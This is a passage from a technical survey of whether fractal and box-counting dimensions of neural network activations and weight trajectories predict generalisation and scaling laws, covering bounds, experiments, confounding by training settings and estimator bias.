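where γ describes the curvature of the training objective and equals 1 for a model that is linear in its weights. In that linear case the reasoning is short. The centres of the balls span a space of at most C(ε) dimensions, and each of these adds at most 1. The part of each gradient that lies outside this space has length at most ε, and together these parts add at most ε²/λ.

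If the inputs lie on an m-dimensional manifold and the gradients vary smoothly with the input, C(ε) grows no faster than ε^(−m). Suppose C(ε) = ε^(−m) exactly and γ = 1. For λ = 0.01, the bound on the effective dimension is 20 when m = 2 and about 73 when m = 10. For λ = 0.0001, the figures are 200 and about 3,400, so the manifold's dimension matters more when the penalty is weak. For m = 2 and λ = 0.01, the bound is tightest at a radius of about 0.32, so it depends on the covering number at that scale and not on the limit as ε goes to zero.

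Activations are one part of these gradients. In a network with one hidden layer, the gradient with respect to the output weights is the hidden layer's activation, up to a constant factor. A cover of the gradients therefore gives a cover of the activations, but the reverse may not hold, because the gradients with respect to the earlier weights may vary more. If only the output weights are trained, the gradients and activations are the same up to that factor.

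In their experiments, Kharel and colleagues found that the linear version of the effective dimension was much lower after training than at initialisation. Scores computed from the bound also tracked the observed gaps on both artificial and real data. Their gap has an unusual meaning, though. It compares the training labels with new noisy labels for the same inputs, so it doesn't cover inputs that the network has never seen. (Bounds based on the trajectory of the weights do cover new inputs.)

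### Predicting scaling laws

The most specific numerical prediction concerns the scaling law by which a network's test loss often falls in proportion to N^(−α), where N is the number of parameters. *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (Sharma and Kaplan, 2020) proposes that α is about 4/d, where d is the intrinsic dimension of the activations in the last hidden layer.

They reason from a covering argument. Suppose a network divides a d-dimensional manifold into N cells of width s = N^(−1/d) and fits a linear function in each. A linear function misses a smooth curve by about s², so the squared error is about s⁴, or N^(−4/d). Networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged, compute piecewise linear functions. The argument assumes unlimited training data, so it concerns how well a network of a given size can fit the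 task, not the gap between training and test loss. Bahri and colleagues extend the reasoning to the number of training examples.

To test the prediction, Sharma and Kaplan trained "student" networks to imitate random "teacher" networks with 2 to 19 input features. They measured α from students of different sizes and estimated d separately, mostly with TwoNN. If the prediction is right, 4/α should equal d. These are some of the results in the published version, *Scaling Laws from the Data Manifold Dimension* (Sharma and Kaplan, 2022):

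| Task | 4/α from the test loss | Estimated dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher with 2 features | 3.89 | 1.89 |
| Teacher with 8 features | 6.59 | 7.36 |
| Teacher with 12 features | 9.97 | 10.51 |
| Teacher with 19 features | 13.28 | 13.74 |
| CIFAR-10 images | 17.83 | 17.04 |
| GPT-2 (117 million parameters) | about 53 | over 90 |

CIFAR-10 and the artificial tasks fit well, except for the two-feature teacher. The trends were less clear on three other image datasets, and Bahri and colleagues also found a less clear relationship on standard image datasets when they varied the amount of data.

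For GPT-2, Sharma and Kaplan claim only that α should be at least 4/d, because the covering argument gives an upper bound on the loss. One reason α may be larger is that a task may split into independent parts. They built teachers that added together the outputs of two or three smaller teachers with separate inputs. The parts' dimensions added up, but α depended only on the part with the highest dimension, because a student can learn each part separately. A high total dimension therefore doesn't have to mean slow improvement.

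The GPT-2 result depends on how one samples the activations. The estimate of over 90 came from the last tokens of 10,000 separate texts. When Sharma and Kaplan used 1,024 tokens from a single passage instead, they got about 7. The inequality would then require α to be at least 0.57, but the measured value is 0.076.

Later papers on language models differ on whether dimension is the right explanation. *On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents* (2026) still relies on Sharma and Kaplan's inequality to explain why the exponents are so small. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) estimates dimension from a model's internal representations, but describes it as only a coarse proxy for the complexity of the data. By contrast, *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) finds scaling laws in models trained on random walks, where the data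 are sequences of discrete tokens with no obvious manifold.

*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) predicts how loss falls with the amount of data without using dimension. Its formula uses only how quickly the correlation between tokens fades with distance and how much easier the next token is to predict as the context grows. The formula has no adjustable parameters, and it closely matched the results of training GPT-2 and LLaMA-style models on two text datasets. Dimension is therefore not necessary for explaining the scaling exponents, even if it is related to them.

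### Loose bounds and large constants

The theorems about dimension give upper bounds on error. At a given sample size, the value of these bounds depends only on the covering number at the scale the sample can resolve, and the dimension can be a poor guide to that number.

A curve of length 1,000, coiled in a high-dimensional space so that separate stretches never share a box, has dimension 1 and needs 1,000/ε boxes of side ε. A square of side 1 has dimension 2 and needs 1/ε². At ε = 0.1 that is 10,000 boxes for the curve and 100 for the square. The counts become equal only at ε = 0.001, when each set needs a million. In samples of fewer than about a million points, the points therefore lie closer together on the square, although it has the higher dimension.

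A language model with a limited context is a more extreme case because its set of activations is finite. The set's box-counting dimension is zero, so Nakada and Imaizumi's exponent would be close to its best possible value of 1. But their constant C depends on the largest value of N(ε) × ε^d, which approaches the number of points in the set as d goes to zero. That number was about 10^4,699 in the earlier example with a vocabulary of 50,000, so the favourable exponent is useless at any achievable sample size.

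Weed and Bach prove that the Wasserstein distance may also shrink at very different rates at different sample sizes, and *Minimax Distribution Estimation in Wasserstein Distance* (2018) notes that it often shrinks much faster in small samples than in large ones. In an experiment of ordinary size, the rate may therefore depend on a lower dimension than it does in the theorem's limit, as with the thin rectangle earlier.

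Adding a countable set of points can make a bound much looser but not false. Suppose 99% of the inputs lie on a smooth curve. The other 1% are points with rational coordinates in a 16-dimensional cube, listed in some order, with each half as likely as the one before. By the closure argument, the support has box-counting dimension 16.

With β = 2 and 10,000 examples, the factor n^(−2β/(2β+d)) is about 0.0006 for the curve alone and about 0.16 for the whole support. But the added points barely make the problem harder. Most of their probability is on a few points that appear many times in the sample, and the chance that a new input is an added point missing from the sample is about 1.44/n, or 0.00014. If the labels have no noise, a learner could memorise the repeated points with almost no added error. The bound for d = 16 holds, but it is about 250 times larger than the one for the curve. If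 the added points had no probability and lay away from the curve, they would not belong to the support, and adding them would not change the bound.

Definitions that take probability into account avoid this problem. The Wasserstein dimension allows a small share of the probability to be left uncovered at each scale, so only a few of the added points need covering, and they don't raise the dimension. *Generalization Bounds for Flow-matching Generative Models for Intrinsically Low-dimensional Data* (2026) uses such dimensions to study models that generate new data. *A Statistical Analysis for Supervised Deep Learning with Exponential Families* (2024) uses a related quantity, the entropic dimension, which is never larger than the Minkowski dimension of the support and can give faster rates.

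A high box-counting dimension is weak evidence that a network will generalise badly, since it may come from inputs that almost never occur. A low dimension is more encouraging, but only if the constants are moderate, the later layers are not too sensitive, and the new inputs come from the same distribution as the training data.

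## How well did box-counting dimension predict generalisation when applied to weights?

The most developed test of box-counting dimension as a measure of generalisation uses a network's weights instead of its activations. Since 2020, a series of papers has proved bounds on the generalisation gap in terms of the dimension of the weight trajectory. In experiments on trained networks, the estimated dimension often rose and fell with the gap, but in several cases the training settings explained the gap better, and in others a higher dimension went with a smaller gap.

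Most of these networks learn by stochastic gradient descent (SGD). At each iteration, SGD picks a random batch of training examples and moves the weights a small step in the direction that most reduces the loss on that batch. The learning rate scales the step, and the batch size is the number of examples in each batch. Because each batch is different, the weights can keep jittering after the network has fitted its training data. The trajectory papers study the shape of this jitter.

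### A bound from the shape of the path

In *Hausdorff Dimension, Heavy Tails, and Generalization in Neural Networks*, Şimşekli, Sener and colleagues (2020) observed that SGD's random steps are sometimes heavy-tailed, meaning that very large jumps are much more common than under a bell curve. They modelled training as a continuous-time random process with such jumps, described by a tail index that is 2 for Brownian motion and lower for heavier tails. Paths with heavier tails have a lower Hausdorff dimension, and the paper proves that a lower dimension gives a smaller bound on the generalisation gap. Heavy-tailed training should therefore generalise better, however many parameters the network has.

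The proof first bounds the gap with covering numbers. It then needs Ahlfors regularity, the evenness condition from the spanning-tree method, to replace box-counting dimension with Hausdorff dimension. Birdal and colleagues removed this step, and with it the assumption about the random process, by estimating the upper box dimension directly from a spanning tree. Their inequality holds for every weight vector on the trajectory at once, with probability at least 1 − γ:

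gap ≤ 2B √( [(d + 1) log²(nL²) + log(7M/γ)] / n )

Here n is the number of training examples, d is the upper box dimension of the trajectory and B is the largest possible loss. L is the Lipschitz constant of the loss with respect to the weights. M measures how strongly the trajectory depends on the training data, and equals 1 if the two are independent. The inequality holds only once n is large enough, and the theorem gives no threshold.

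The dimension enters the bound through a covering argument. Suppose N(δ) balls of radius δ cover a fixed set of weight vectors. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the gap at the centre of one ball, and making the bound hold at all N(δ) centres adds a term of log N(δ), or about d log(1/δ). Any other weight vector in the set lies within δ of a centre, so its losses differ from those at the centre by at most Lδ. Choosing δ = 1/(L√n) makes Lδ equal to 1/√n and log(1/δ) equal to half of log(nL²). The theorem has the square of log(nL²), so it is somewhat looser than this sketch.

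With 50,000 examples, B = L = M = 1, γ = 0.05 and d = 2, the bound is about 0.17. If d were instead the network's parameter count, say ten million, the bound would be about 306, which is useless for a loss that never exceeds 1. But lowering d from 2 to 1.5 only reduces the bound to about 0.15, so the theorem gives little reason to expect small differences in dimension to matter for generalisation.

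The constant M is harder to judge. In this example, its term equals the dimension term when M is about 10^150. But M could reach 10^50,000, the number of ways to assign ten labels to 50,000 images, if every training label could be recovered from the trajectory. The bound would then be about 3.

Birdal and colleagues tested the prediction on AlexNet, an early image classifier, and on three smaller networks. They estimated the dimension from the last 1,000 weight vectors for AlexNet and the last 200 for the others. Lower dimensions went with higher test accuracy and smaller generalisation gaps, and the pattern also appeared when they replaced SGD with either of two other training algorithms. For AlexNet on CIFAR-100, they reported Kendall correlations of 0.93, 0.36 and 0.73 at three batch sizes. Kendall's coefficient is the share of model pairs that two measures put in the same order, minus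 the share they put in opposite orders, so a value of 0.36 means the dimension ordered about 68% of pairs correctly.

They also added the estimated dimension to the training loss of LeNet-5, a small image classifier, so that training would push the dimension down. Test accuracy on CIFAR-10 improved, most clearly at learning rates where ordinary training did badly. This is closer to a causal test than a correlation is, although the penalty may have helped by changing the training trajectory in some way other than lowering its dimension.

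### Measuring distance by the loss

The Lipschitz constant L is a weak point, because in a deep network it can be enormous. Dupuis, Deligiannidis and Simsekli (2023), in *Generalization Bounds using Data-Dependent Fractal Dimensions*, avoid it by changing how they measure distance. The distance between two weight vectors becomes the average absolute difference between their losses on the training examples:

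ρ(w, w′) = (1/n) Σ |ℓ(w, zᵢ) − ℓ(w′, zᵢ)|

Two networks that differ only in the order of their hidden units are then at distance zero, even if their weight vectors are far apart. The covering argument still works, because every weight vector in a ball of radius δ has nearly the same training loss as the centre. The expected loss on new data may differ between that vector and the centre, and controlling this difference requires a more complicated measure of dependence between the data and the trajectory. *Uniform Generalization Bounds on Data-Dependent Hypothesis Sets via PAC-Bayesian Theory* (2024) later derived bounds for both kinds of distance within one framework.

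### How much the learning rate explains

Tan, García-Redondo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limitations of Fractal Dimension as a Measure of Generalization*, repeated the experiments of Dupuis and colleagues and examined them much more closely. They used all 36 combinations of six learning rates and six batch sizes. After each network had converged, they trained it for another 5,000 iterations and used a spanning tree to estimate the dimension of that part of the training trajectory, with both Euclidean distance and the loss-based distance.

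The table gives Spearman's rank correlation with the generalisation gap. The correlation is 1 if two measures rank the networks identically, −1 if the rankings are reversed, and near 0 if they are unrelated. The housing task is to predict Californian house prices.

| Network and data | Euclidean dimension | Loss-based dimension | Length of final weight vector | Learning rate / batch size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
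| 5 layers, housing | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.29 |
| 7 layers, housing | 0.45 | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.15 |
| 5 layers, MNIST | 0.67 | 0.77 | −0.93 | −0.95 |
| 7 layers, MNIST | 0.78 | 0.88 | −0.97 | −0.98 |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.85 | −0.31 | −0.98 | −0.98 |

Nine of the ten correlations for dimension are positive, as the theory predicts. The exception is the loss-based dimension for AlexNet, where several networks with high learning rates had very high dimensions but small generalisation gaps. Tan and colleagues could not find out why such networks appeared in their experiment but not in the earlier one.

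On the image tasks, though, the ratio of learning rate to batch size ranked the generalisation gaps better than the dimension did. For the seven-layer MNIST network, the ratio had a correlation of −0.98 with the gap, compared with 0.78 for the Euclidean dimension, even though the ratio is not a measurement of the trained network. If a higher learning rate lowers both the dimension and the gap, the two will be correlated even if neither affects the other.

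To test for this, Tan and colleagues computed partial correlations at each batch size, correlating what was left of each quantity after removing the part that a regression on learning rate could predict. For the seven-layer MNIST network, the partial correlation for the Euclidean version fell from 0.81 at a batch size of 32 to 0.19 at 256. For the loss-based version, it fell from 0.82 to 0.30 but stayed statistically significant at every batch size, the best result for dimension in this analysis. For the five-layer MNIST network, the Euclidean partial correlation was 0.63 at a batch size of 32 and between −0.08 and 0.22 at the others.

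The results on the housing data were worse. Most of the partial correlations between dimension and generalisation gap were close to zero or negative, and the one for the loss-based dimension was −0.82 in the seven-layer network at the largest batch size. Tan and colleagues suggest that the loss-based dimension may be the better measure, because the learning rate explained its correlations less often. But many of the correlations that remained on the housing data had the wrong sign, meaning that higher dimensions went with smaller generalisation gaps.

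A second analysis compared runs that shared both settings and differed only in their random seed. Tan and colleagues computed how much information the dimension gives about the gap within each group of such runs, then shuffled the values inside each group to see how much would appear by chance. The dependence was not significant in 20 of the 24 tests on MNIST, but it was significant in most tests on the housing data.

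The two tests can disagree. At a batch size of 32, the seven-layer MNIST network had a Euclidean partial correlation of 0.81 but no significant dependence in the second test. The regression may have missed part of the learning rate's effect. Ten seeds per setting may also have been too few to detect a weak relationship, so the MNIST results do not rule one out. The dependence found on the housing data does not by itself support the theory, because the second test does not distinguish positive from negative relationships.

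To check whether the estimates were stable, Tan and colleagues also trained the networks for 15,000 extra iterations and estimated the dimension separately for each block of 5,000. The average Euclidean dimension changed by less than 1%. The ranking of the networks was less stable. For AlexNet, the rank correlation between the first and last blocks was 0.92 for the Euclidean dimension but only 0.14 for the loss-based dimension.

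### Bad starting points and wider networks

Two further experiments kept the learning rate and batch size fixed, so neither setting could produce a misleading correlation.

The first experiment used adversarial initialisation, a way of making networks that fit their training data but generalise badly. Tan and colleagues trained a network on random labels until it had memorised them, then trained it on the correct labels, starting from the memorised weights. These networks had larger generalisation gaps than networks with ordinary random starting weights, so their trajectories should have had higher dimensions. With both kinds of distance, the dimensions were higher for AlexNet on CIFAR-10 but lower for a five-layer network on MNIST and a convolutional network on CIFAR-10.

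This does not disprove the theorems, because the term for dependence on the training data could be large enough to allow a wide generalisation gap even when the dimension is low. Tan and colleagues suspect that this term dominates in some of their experiments. But no one knows how to measure it in a real network, so a low dimension alone cannot rule out a poor starting point.

The second experiment varied the width of a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-100. As such networks get wider, their test accuracy can rise, fall and then rise again, a pattern called double descent. The Euclidean dimension also showed a double-descent pattern, while the loss-based dimension was erratic. The generalisation gap moved in only one direction as width increased, and neither dimension followed it. The Euclidean dimension was therefore more closely related to test accuracy than to the gap that appears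 in the theorem. Test accuracy and the gap can follow different patterns because networks of some widths did not reach 100% training accuracy.

Tan and colleagues found no pattern that explained when the dimension predicted generalisation and when it didn't. They trained only with plain SGD at a constant learning rate, without weight decay or batch normalisation (a common way of rescaling activations during training), to stay within the theory's assumptions, so their results don't show how the measure behaves under more typical training.

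### A real trajectory is a finite set

There is also a gap between the theorems and all of these experiments. A real run of T iterations visits at most T points, so its box-counting dimension is zero. *Generalization Bounds using Lower Tail Exponents in Stochastic Optimizers* (Hodgkinson, Simsekli and colleagues, 2022) points out that the same is true of all fractal dimensions. The experiments' estimates instead describe how the recorded points are arranged at the scale of the steps between them.

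For a finite set, the part of the bound that comes from geometry can be very small. Suppose 5,000 weight vectors are chosen without looking at the training data, there are 50,000 training examples, and losses lie between 0 and 1. By Hoeffding's inequality, with 95% probability the generalisation gap is at most about 0.011 for all 5,000 vectors at once, wherever they lie. A much larger gap is therefore hard to explain unless the weights depend on the training data, and the dimension does not measure that dependence.

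Several papers replace the dimension of the trajectory with a quantity that does not vanish. Hodgkinson and colleagues start from a point near a minimum and look at where the next step lands. If the probability of landing within a distance r of that point falls like r^α as r shrinks, they call α the lower tail exponent, which is like a pointwise dimension for the next step. Their bound on the expected gap is roughly a constant times √(α/n), plus a term for dependence on the data.

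Hodgkinson and colleagues estimated α from 200 iterations after each of three networks had reached 100% training accuracy on MNIST or CIFAR-10. In every configuration, α was positively correlated with the generalisation gap. But α also changed steadily with the ratio of learning rate to batch size, and they say they have not tested whether the correlation would hold if that ratio were fixed. Their exponent is also an approximation for ordinary SGD, which chooses among a finite number of batches and so has finitely many possible next steps.

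*Fractal Structure and Generalization Properties of Stochastic Optimization Algorithms* (Camuto, Deligiannidis and colleagues, 2021) instead analyses where the weights would be if training ran forever. Under suitable conditions, they settle into a fixed distribution whose support can be a fractal.

One of their examples has a single weight w and two training examples, with losses w²/2 and w²/2 − w. SGD picks one at random at each step. With a learning rate of 2/3, the first example moves w to w/3 and the second moves it to w/3 + 2/3. These two moves shrink the segment from 0 to 1 onto its left and right thirds. Repeating them forever produces the Cantor set, which has dimension 0.631.

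The same example shows how the learning rate η can control the dimension. Each move multiplies distances by 1 − η. When η is at least 1/2, the two images overlap in at most one point, so the dimension is log 2 / log(1/(1 − η)). With the same training examples, the dimension is 1 at a learning rate of 0.5 and 0.30 at 0.9.

Camuto and colleagues define the dimension of the final distribution as the smallest Hausdorff dimension of any set that carries all of its probability. But the covering argument needs a set with a small box-counting dimension, so for any small ε, they find a bounded set that carries nearly all the probability and whose upper box-counting dimension is at most ε above the Hausdorff dimension of the distribution.

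Leaving out rare points matters because even countably many of them can raise the box-counting dimension. For example, suppose the final distribution gave some probability to every fraction between 0 and 1. The set of all these fractions has dimension 1, but a finite set of them with 99.9% of the probability has dimension 0. The resulting bound applies to a weight vector drawn from the final distribution, so it does not have to hold for every point training might reach.

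Even a dimension of zero guarantees little unless the dependence on the data is also controlled. If every batch contains the whole training set, no randomness is left and, under the conditions of the theorem, the weights converge to a single point, so the dimension is zero. However, Camuto and colleagues note that M, which measures the dependence on the data, can then become arbitrarily large. They say the main limitation of their theory is that it describes infinitely long training.

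### Bounds for finite trajectories

Andreeva, Dupuis and colleagues (2024), in *Topological Generalization Bounds for Discrete-Time Stochastic Optimization Algorithms*, drop the dimension altogether. Their bound uses E_α, the sum of powers of edge lengths from the spanning-tree method. It depends on the value of E_α for the actual trajectory instead of its rate of growth:

gap ≤ 2B √( 2 log(1 + K E_α) / n ) + 2B/√n + dependence term, where K = 2(2L√n / B)^α

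This holds for any number of training examples and any α between 0 and 1. With α = 0, every edge counts as 1, so E_α is the number of edges, T − 1. With α = 1, E_α is the total length of the tree. The bound is smaller with α = 1 than with α = 0 if the average edge is shorter than B/(2L√n), a distance over which the loss can change by at most B/(2√n). Unlike a dimension, E₁ doubles if the trajectory doubles in size.

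Their second quantity, positive magnitude, is roughly the number of points that are distinct at a chosen scale s. For two points a distance t apart, it equals 2/(1 + e^(−st)), which is 1 when they coincide and approaches 2 as they move apart.

Andreeva and colleagues tested both quantities on vision transformers and graph neural networks, again with 36 combinations of learning rate and batch size. They computed Kendall's coefficient while varying one setting and holding the other fixed, then averaged the results. The table gives this average for the loss-based distance.

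| Network and data | Dimension | Tree length E₁ | Positive magnitude (s = √n) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, CIFAR-10 | 0.13 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Swin, CIFAR-100 | 0.11 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| GraphSAGE, MNIST | −0.27 | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| GatedGCN, MNIST | 0.11 | 0.72 | 0.85 |

For ViT, nearly all of the tree length's improvement over the dimension came from the batch size. When only the learning rate varied, the two had similar coefficients, 0.93 for the dimension and 0.95 for the tree length. When only the batch size varied, the dimension had a coefficient of −0.67 and the tree length 0.67.

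These averages are less sensitive to confounding than a plain correlation, but some confounding remains because one setting is always changing. In Tan and colleagues' experiments, the ratio of learning rate to batch size had an average coefficient of −0.91 on the seven-layer MNIST network. This ratio contains no information about the trained weights, so a quantity can have a coefficient close to 1 in magnitude without measuring anything about them.

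The dependence term remained impossible to compute until Tuci, Bastian and colleagues (2025), in *Stability, Complexity and Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds*, replaced it with a stability parameter β. This measures how much the losses along the trajectory can change when one training example is replaced. One of their bounds uses the upper box dimension d. Leaving out smaller terms and constants, the expected value of the largest gap on the trajectory is at most of order

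β^(1/3) (1 + B √(d log(1/δ))),

where δ is a small covering radius. Stability now multiplies the term with the dimension instead of being added to it, so a high dimension does less harm when training is stable. The price is a slower rate. If β shrinks like 1/n, the bound shrinks like n^(−1/3) instead of n^(−1/2), apart from logarithms. A finite trajectory still has d = 0, so Tuci and colleagues also prove versions with E_α and positive magnitude.

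Tuci and colleagues estimated such a bound for a vision transformer and a graph network. The largest gaps in accuracy were between 4.6 and 12.8 percentage points, and the bounds were between 48 and 105 points, roughly 8 to 15 times as large. Two of the eight bounds exceeded 100 points and so guaranteed nothing. The estimates of β were also optimistic, because they came from 500 held-out examples instead of every possible input. The calculation used only β and the number of iterations, to avoid estimating Lipschitz constants, so its results are not evidence that the dimension makes the bound tighter.

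### From weights to activations

None of these bounds applies to the dimension of activations, because the covering argument relies on counting the different networks that training might have produced, while the activations come from one network with fixed weights. The two dimensions can also differ arbitrarily. If the weights never move, the trajectory has dimension zero whatever the dimension of the activations. The activations can also have dimension zero after a rough trajectory, if the layer outputs the same vector for every input.

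The loss-based distance brings the weight and activation measures closer, because it compares networks by their losses on the training data. These losses can be arranged in a table with a row for each weight vector on the trajectory and a column for each training example. Dupuis and colleagues measure the dimension of the set of rows, which describes variation between networks. A study of activations takes a single row, replaces each loss with a layer's activation for that example, and measures the dimension of the set of cells, which describes variation between inputs.

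The finite-set problem is also less serious for activations of images, because 5,000 activations are a sample from a distribution, and drawing more inputs can bring the estimate closer to the dimension of the distribution's support, whereas a trajectory with 5,000 points is already the complete object that the theorem describes. Drawing more inputs doesn't solve the problem for a language model with a limited context, because its full set of activations is also finite.

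Studies of activations face the same confounding as studies of weights. Learning rate, batch size and width can all affect both a network's activations and its generalisation gap, so a correlation across networks with different settings is weak evidence that the dimension itself matters. Comparing the dimension with learning rate and batch size as predictors needs no extra measurements of those two settings, since both are known before training starts. Adversarial initialisation is as useful a test for activations as for weights, because it changes the gap while leaving the architecture, the final training data and those settings the same.

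## Do dimension estimates track the true dimension of activations?

Dimension estimates usually rise over a network's early layers and fall over its later ones. In most image networks the true dimension cannot rise from one layer to the next, so the rise in the estimates must have another cause. Schulte and Rügamer conclude that the estimates do not track the true dimension, even in relative terms. Their argument concerns the limit as ε goes to zero, so an estimate may still be useful for describing the activations at larger scales.

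### Why a layer cannot raise the dimension

Suppose a map f is Lipschitz with constant L, so it never stretches a distance by more than a factor of L. As noted earlier, a cover of a set A by balls of radius ε then gives a cover of the image f(A) by the same number of balls of radius Lε. Writing N_A and N_f(A) for the two covering numbers, we get N_f(A)(Lε) ≤ N_A(ε), and so

log N_f(A)(Lε) / log(1/(Lε)) ≤ log N_A(ε) / (log(1/ε) − log L).

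As ε goes to zero, log(1/ε) grows without bound while log L stays fixed, so log L does not affect the limit. The box-counting dimension of f(A) is therefore at most that of A, and the same holds separately for the upper and lower versions. For example, a layer that stretches some distances by a factor of a million still maps a smooth curve to a set of dimension at most 1.

A continuous map can still raise dimension. Hilbert's space-filling curve, for example, maps a segment continuously onto a whole square. It can send points a distance r apart to points about √r apart, so the factor by which it stretches distances, √r/r, grows without limit as r shrinks.

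Schulte and Rügamer prove the matching results for the other two dimensions. For Hausdorff dimension, f enlarges each piece of a cover by at most a factor of L, so the sum of the diameters, each raised to a power α, grows by at most a factor of L^α. If that sum can be made arbitrarily small for A, it can for f(A) too. For pointwise dimension, f sends the ball of radius r around x into the ball of radius Lr around f(x), which therefore holds at least as much probability. As the balls shrink, the probability around f(x) therefore cannot fall faster than the probability around x.

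A layer can lower all these dimensions because it can map many inputs to the same activation. The dimensions stay the same if the layer also never shrinks a distance by more than some fixed factor.

Most network components satisfy the Lipschitz condition, including linear and convolutional layers, pooling, residual connections, softmax, the usual normalisation layers and activation functions such as ReLU. A chain of such components satisfies it too, because the product of their Lipschitz constants is a Lipschitz constant for the chain.

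Hard routing does not raise the upper box dimension of activations. In a mixture-of-experts model, each activation goes only to the few subnetworks that score highest for it, so a tiny change can switch it to a different set of subnetworks. But there are only finitely many such sets, and the layer is normally Lipschitz on bounded activations that share a set, so it cannot raise the dimension of any one group. By finite stability, the upper box dimension of the whole output is the largest among the groups.

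*The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) proves that standard self-attention has no finite constant L over all possible inputs. Its weights depend on products of activations, so they can become more sensitive as the activations get larger. *How Smooth Is Attention?* (2023) shows that a finite L exists if every token's vector lies within a fixed radius, and that L then grows no faster than the square root of the sequence length. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, also describes attention as Lipschitz locally but not globally. Most language models normalise activations just before attention, which keeps its inputs bounded, so the theorem applies when the context is limited.

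However, it applies to the activations at all positions together, whereas many studies record only those at the last position. Suppose a transformer's input is a vector that varies over a ten-dimensional set, followed by a fixed end marker. Before attention, the activation at the last position is the same for every input, so its dimension is 0. If attention then averages the two positions, the last activation varies with the first vector and has dimension 10. The two positions together have dimension 10 both before and after attention. Similarly, in vision transformers, the "class token" that researchers usually record has the same initial value for every image.

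Schulte and Rügamer's theorem does not rule out rising estimates at the last token of a language model, although they treat such a rise as a violation of it. For language models, they need their separate result that token-based activations have dimension zero in every layer. The theorem does apply directly to the convolutional image networks in which researchers first reported rising estimates.

### The rise and fall across layers

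Ansuini and colleagues ran TwoNN on 14 pretrained image networks, using 500 images from each of seven ImageNet categories. In the VGG and ResNet families, the average estimate rose to between 100 and 120 at 20% to 40% of the network's depth, then fell to low values in the last hidden layer. In an untrained VGG-16, the estimate was nearly flat across layers, so the rise and fall depends on training. *Dimensionality compression and expansion in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) also found that dimension rose in early layers and fell in later ones, in two networks trained on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10.

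Language models have a similar profile. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) reports TwoNN peaks of about 19 to 22 in all six models it tested, even though some had layers two or three times as wide as others. *Shaping Latent Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) found the profile in models of several sizes, with the peak in the middle to deep layers. The profile was already visible at an early training checkpoint. Some researchers interpret the peak as a stage of processing. *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (2024), which used GRIDE, is named after this interpretation.

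Mixing image classes does not explain the rise. If each class lies on its own manifold, the Lipschitz argument applies to each manifold. Schulte and Rügamer plotted the TwoNN estimates for each of the seven ImageNet categories in ResNet-34 and three other networks, and the estimates still rose within single categories.

Ansuini and colleagues describe their estimates above about 20 as lower bounds, because TwoNN tends to underestimate high dimensions. But if the true dimension at the peak is at least 100, that of the input images must be too, and the estimates for the input were much lower. Either the input estimates are far too low or the peak estimates are too high.

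### Bias in both directions

To measure the bias, Schulte and Rügamer drew 5,000 points evenly from balls of known dimension, 20 times for each dimension. Both TwoNN and maximum likelihood estimation underestimated the dimension, and the shortfall grew sharply with the true dimension. For a 50-dimensional ball, adding axes to the surrounding space made little difference.

A bias that depended only on the true dimension would make the estimates wrong but could keep them in the right order. A layer with a higher estimate would then have a higher true dimension, which is impossible under the theorem if that layer comes later in the network. So the error must also depend on something else that changes between layers.

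Noise can push dimension estimates up. *Measuring the Symmetry–Data Exchange Rate* (2026) tested TwoNN on 500 noisy points from spheres of one to eight dimensions in a 32-dimensional space. The estimates were roughly 2 to 18 times too high, with a one-dimensional circle estimated at 18.7. If the circle has radius 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05 along each axis, the noise moves a typical point by about 0.28, while neighbouring points on the circle are only about 0.013 apart, so TwoNN measures the noise instead of the circle. The average error exceeded the 50% limit set in advance, so the study drew no conclusions from its estimates on real activations.

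Huang, Chen and Chung (2026), in *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle*, tried to correct the downward bias in dimension estimates. Their method simulates points from balls of up to 400 dimensions and picks the dimension whose points best match the data in the ratios of neighbour distances and the angles between the directions to neighbours. The simulated points are subject to the same small-sample effects as the data, so the comparison largely corrects for them.

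The calibrated estimates still rose and fell across layers, as the TwoNN and maximum likelihood estimates did, in AlexNet, VGG-16, ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 with 500 images at a time. Underestimation of high dimensions is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of the pattern.

The height of the peak is much less certain. Huang and colleagues estimated peaks between 115 and 248 in the four networks when they matched only the spread of the angles, but between 17 and 37 at the same layers when they also matched the average angle. In a simulation where the true dimension was 70 and points varied a lot in their distance from the centre, a similar pair of methods gave 66.7 and 22.8 respectively. This favours the higher estimates if activations vary in distance from the centre as the simulated points did, but nobody knows the true dimension of the activations.

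### Distances, norms and entropy

Schulte and Rügamer looked for the cause of the rise in three language models, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B. They took the last-token activations from their 10,000 prompts from Wikipedia articles and ran GRIDE at six scales, from the first and second neighbours up to the 32nd and 64th. The averaged estimates rose in the early layers of all three models and fell later.

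Layer width cannot be the reason, because all three models have 4,096 units in every layer. The angles between activations cannot be the reason either, because the average cosine similarity hardly changed with depth in any model. It was much higher in Pythia (about 0.8) than in the other two.

In the early layers, distances to near and far neighbours grew by similar amounts, which brought their ratio closer to 1 and raised the estimates. For example, if every point's two nearest neighbours are at distances 10 and 11, the ratio is 1.1, and the version of TwoNN that averages logarithms gives 1/log 1.1, or about 10.5. If both distances grow by 10, to 20 and 21, the estimate rises to about 20.5. In later layers, the distances to farther neighbours grew slightly faster, and the estimates fell again.

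The activations also grew longer from layer to layer, and their average length closely followed the neighbour distances. Schulte and Rügamer suggest that a model moves the last token's activation into different regions as it adds the context of each prompt. But growth alone cannot raise the estimates, because doubling every activation doubles both distances and leaves their ratio at 1.1. The estimates depend on whether some differences between activations grow more than others. In the convolutional networks, the activations mostly became shorter with depth, and the estimates still rose at first.

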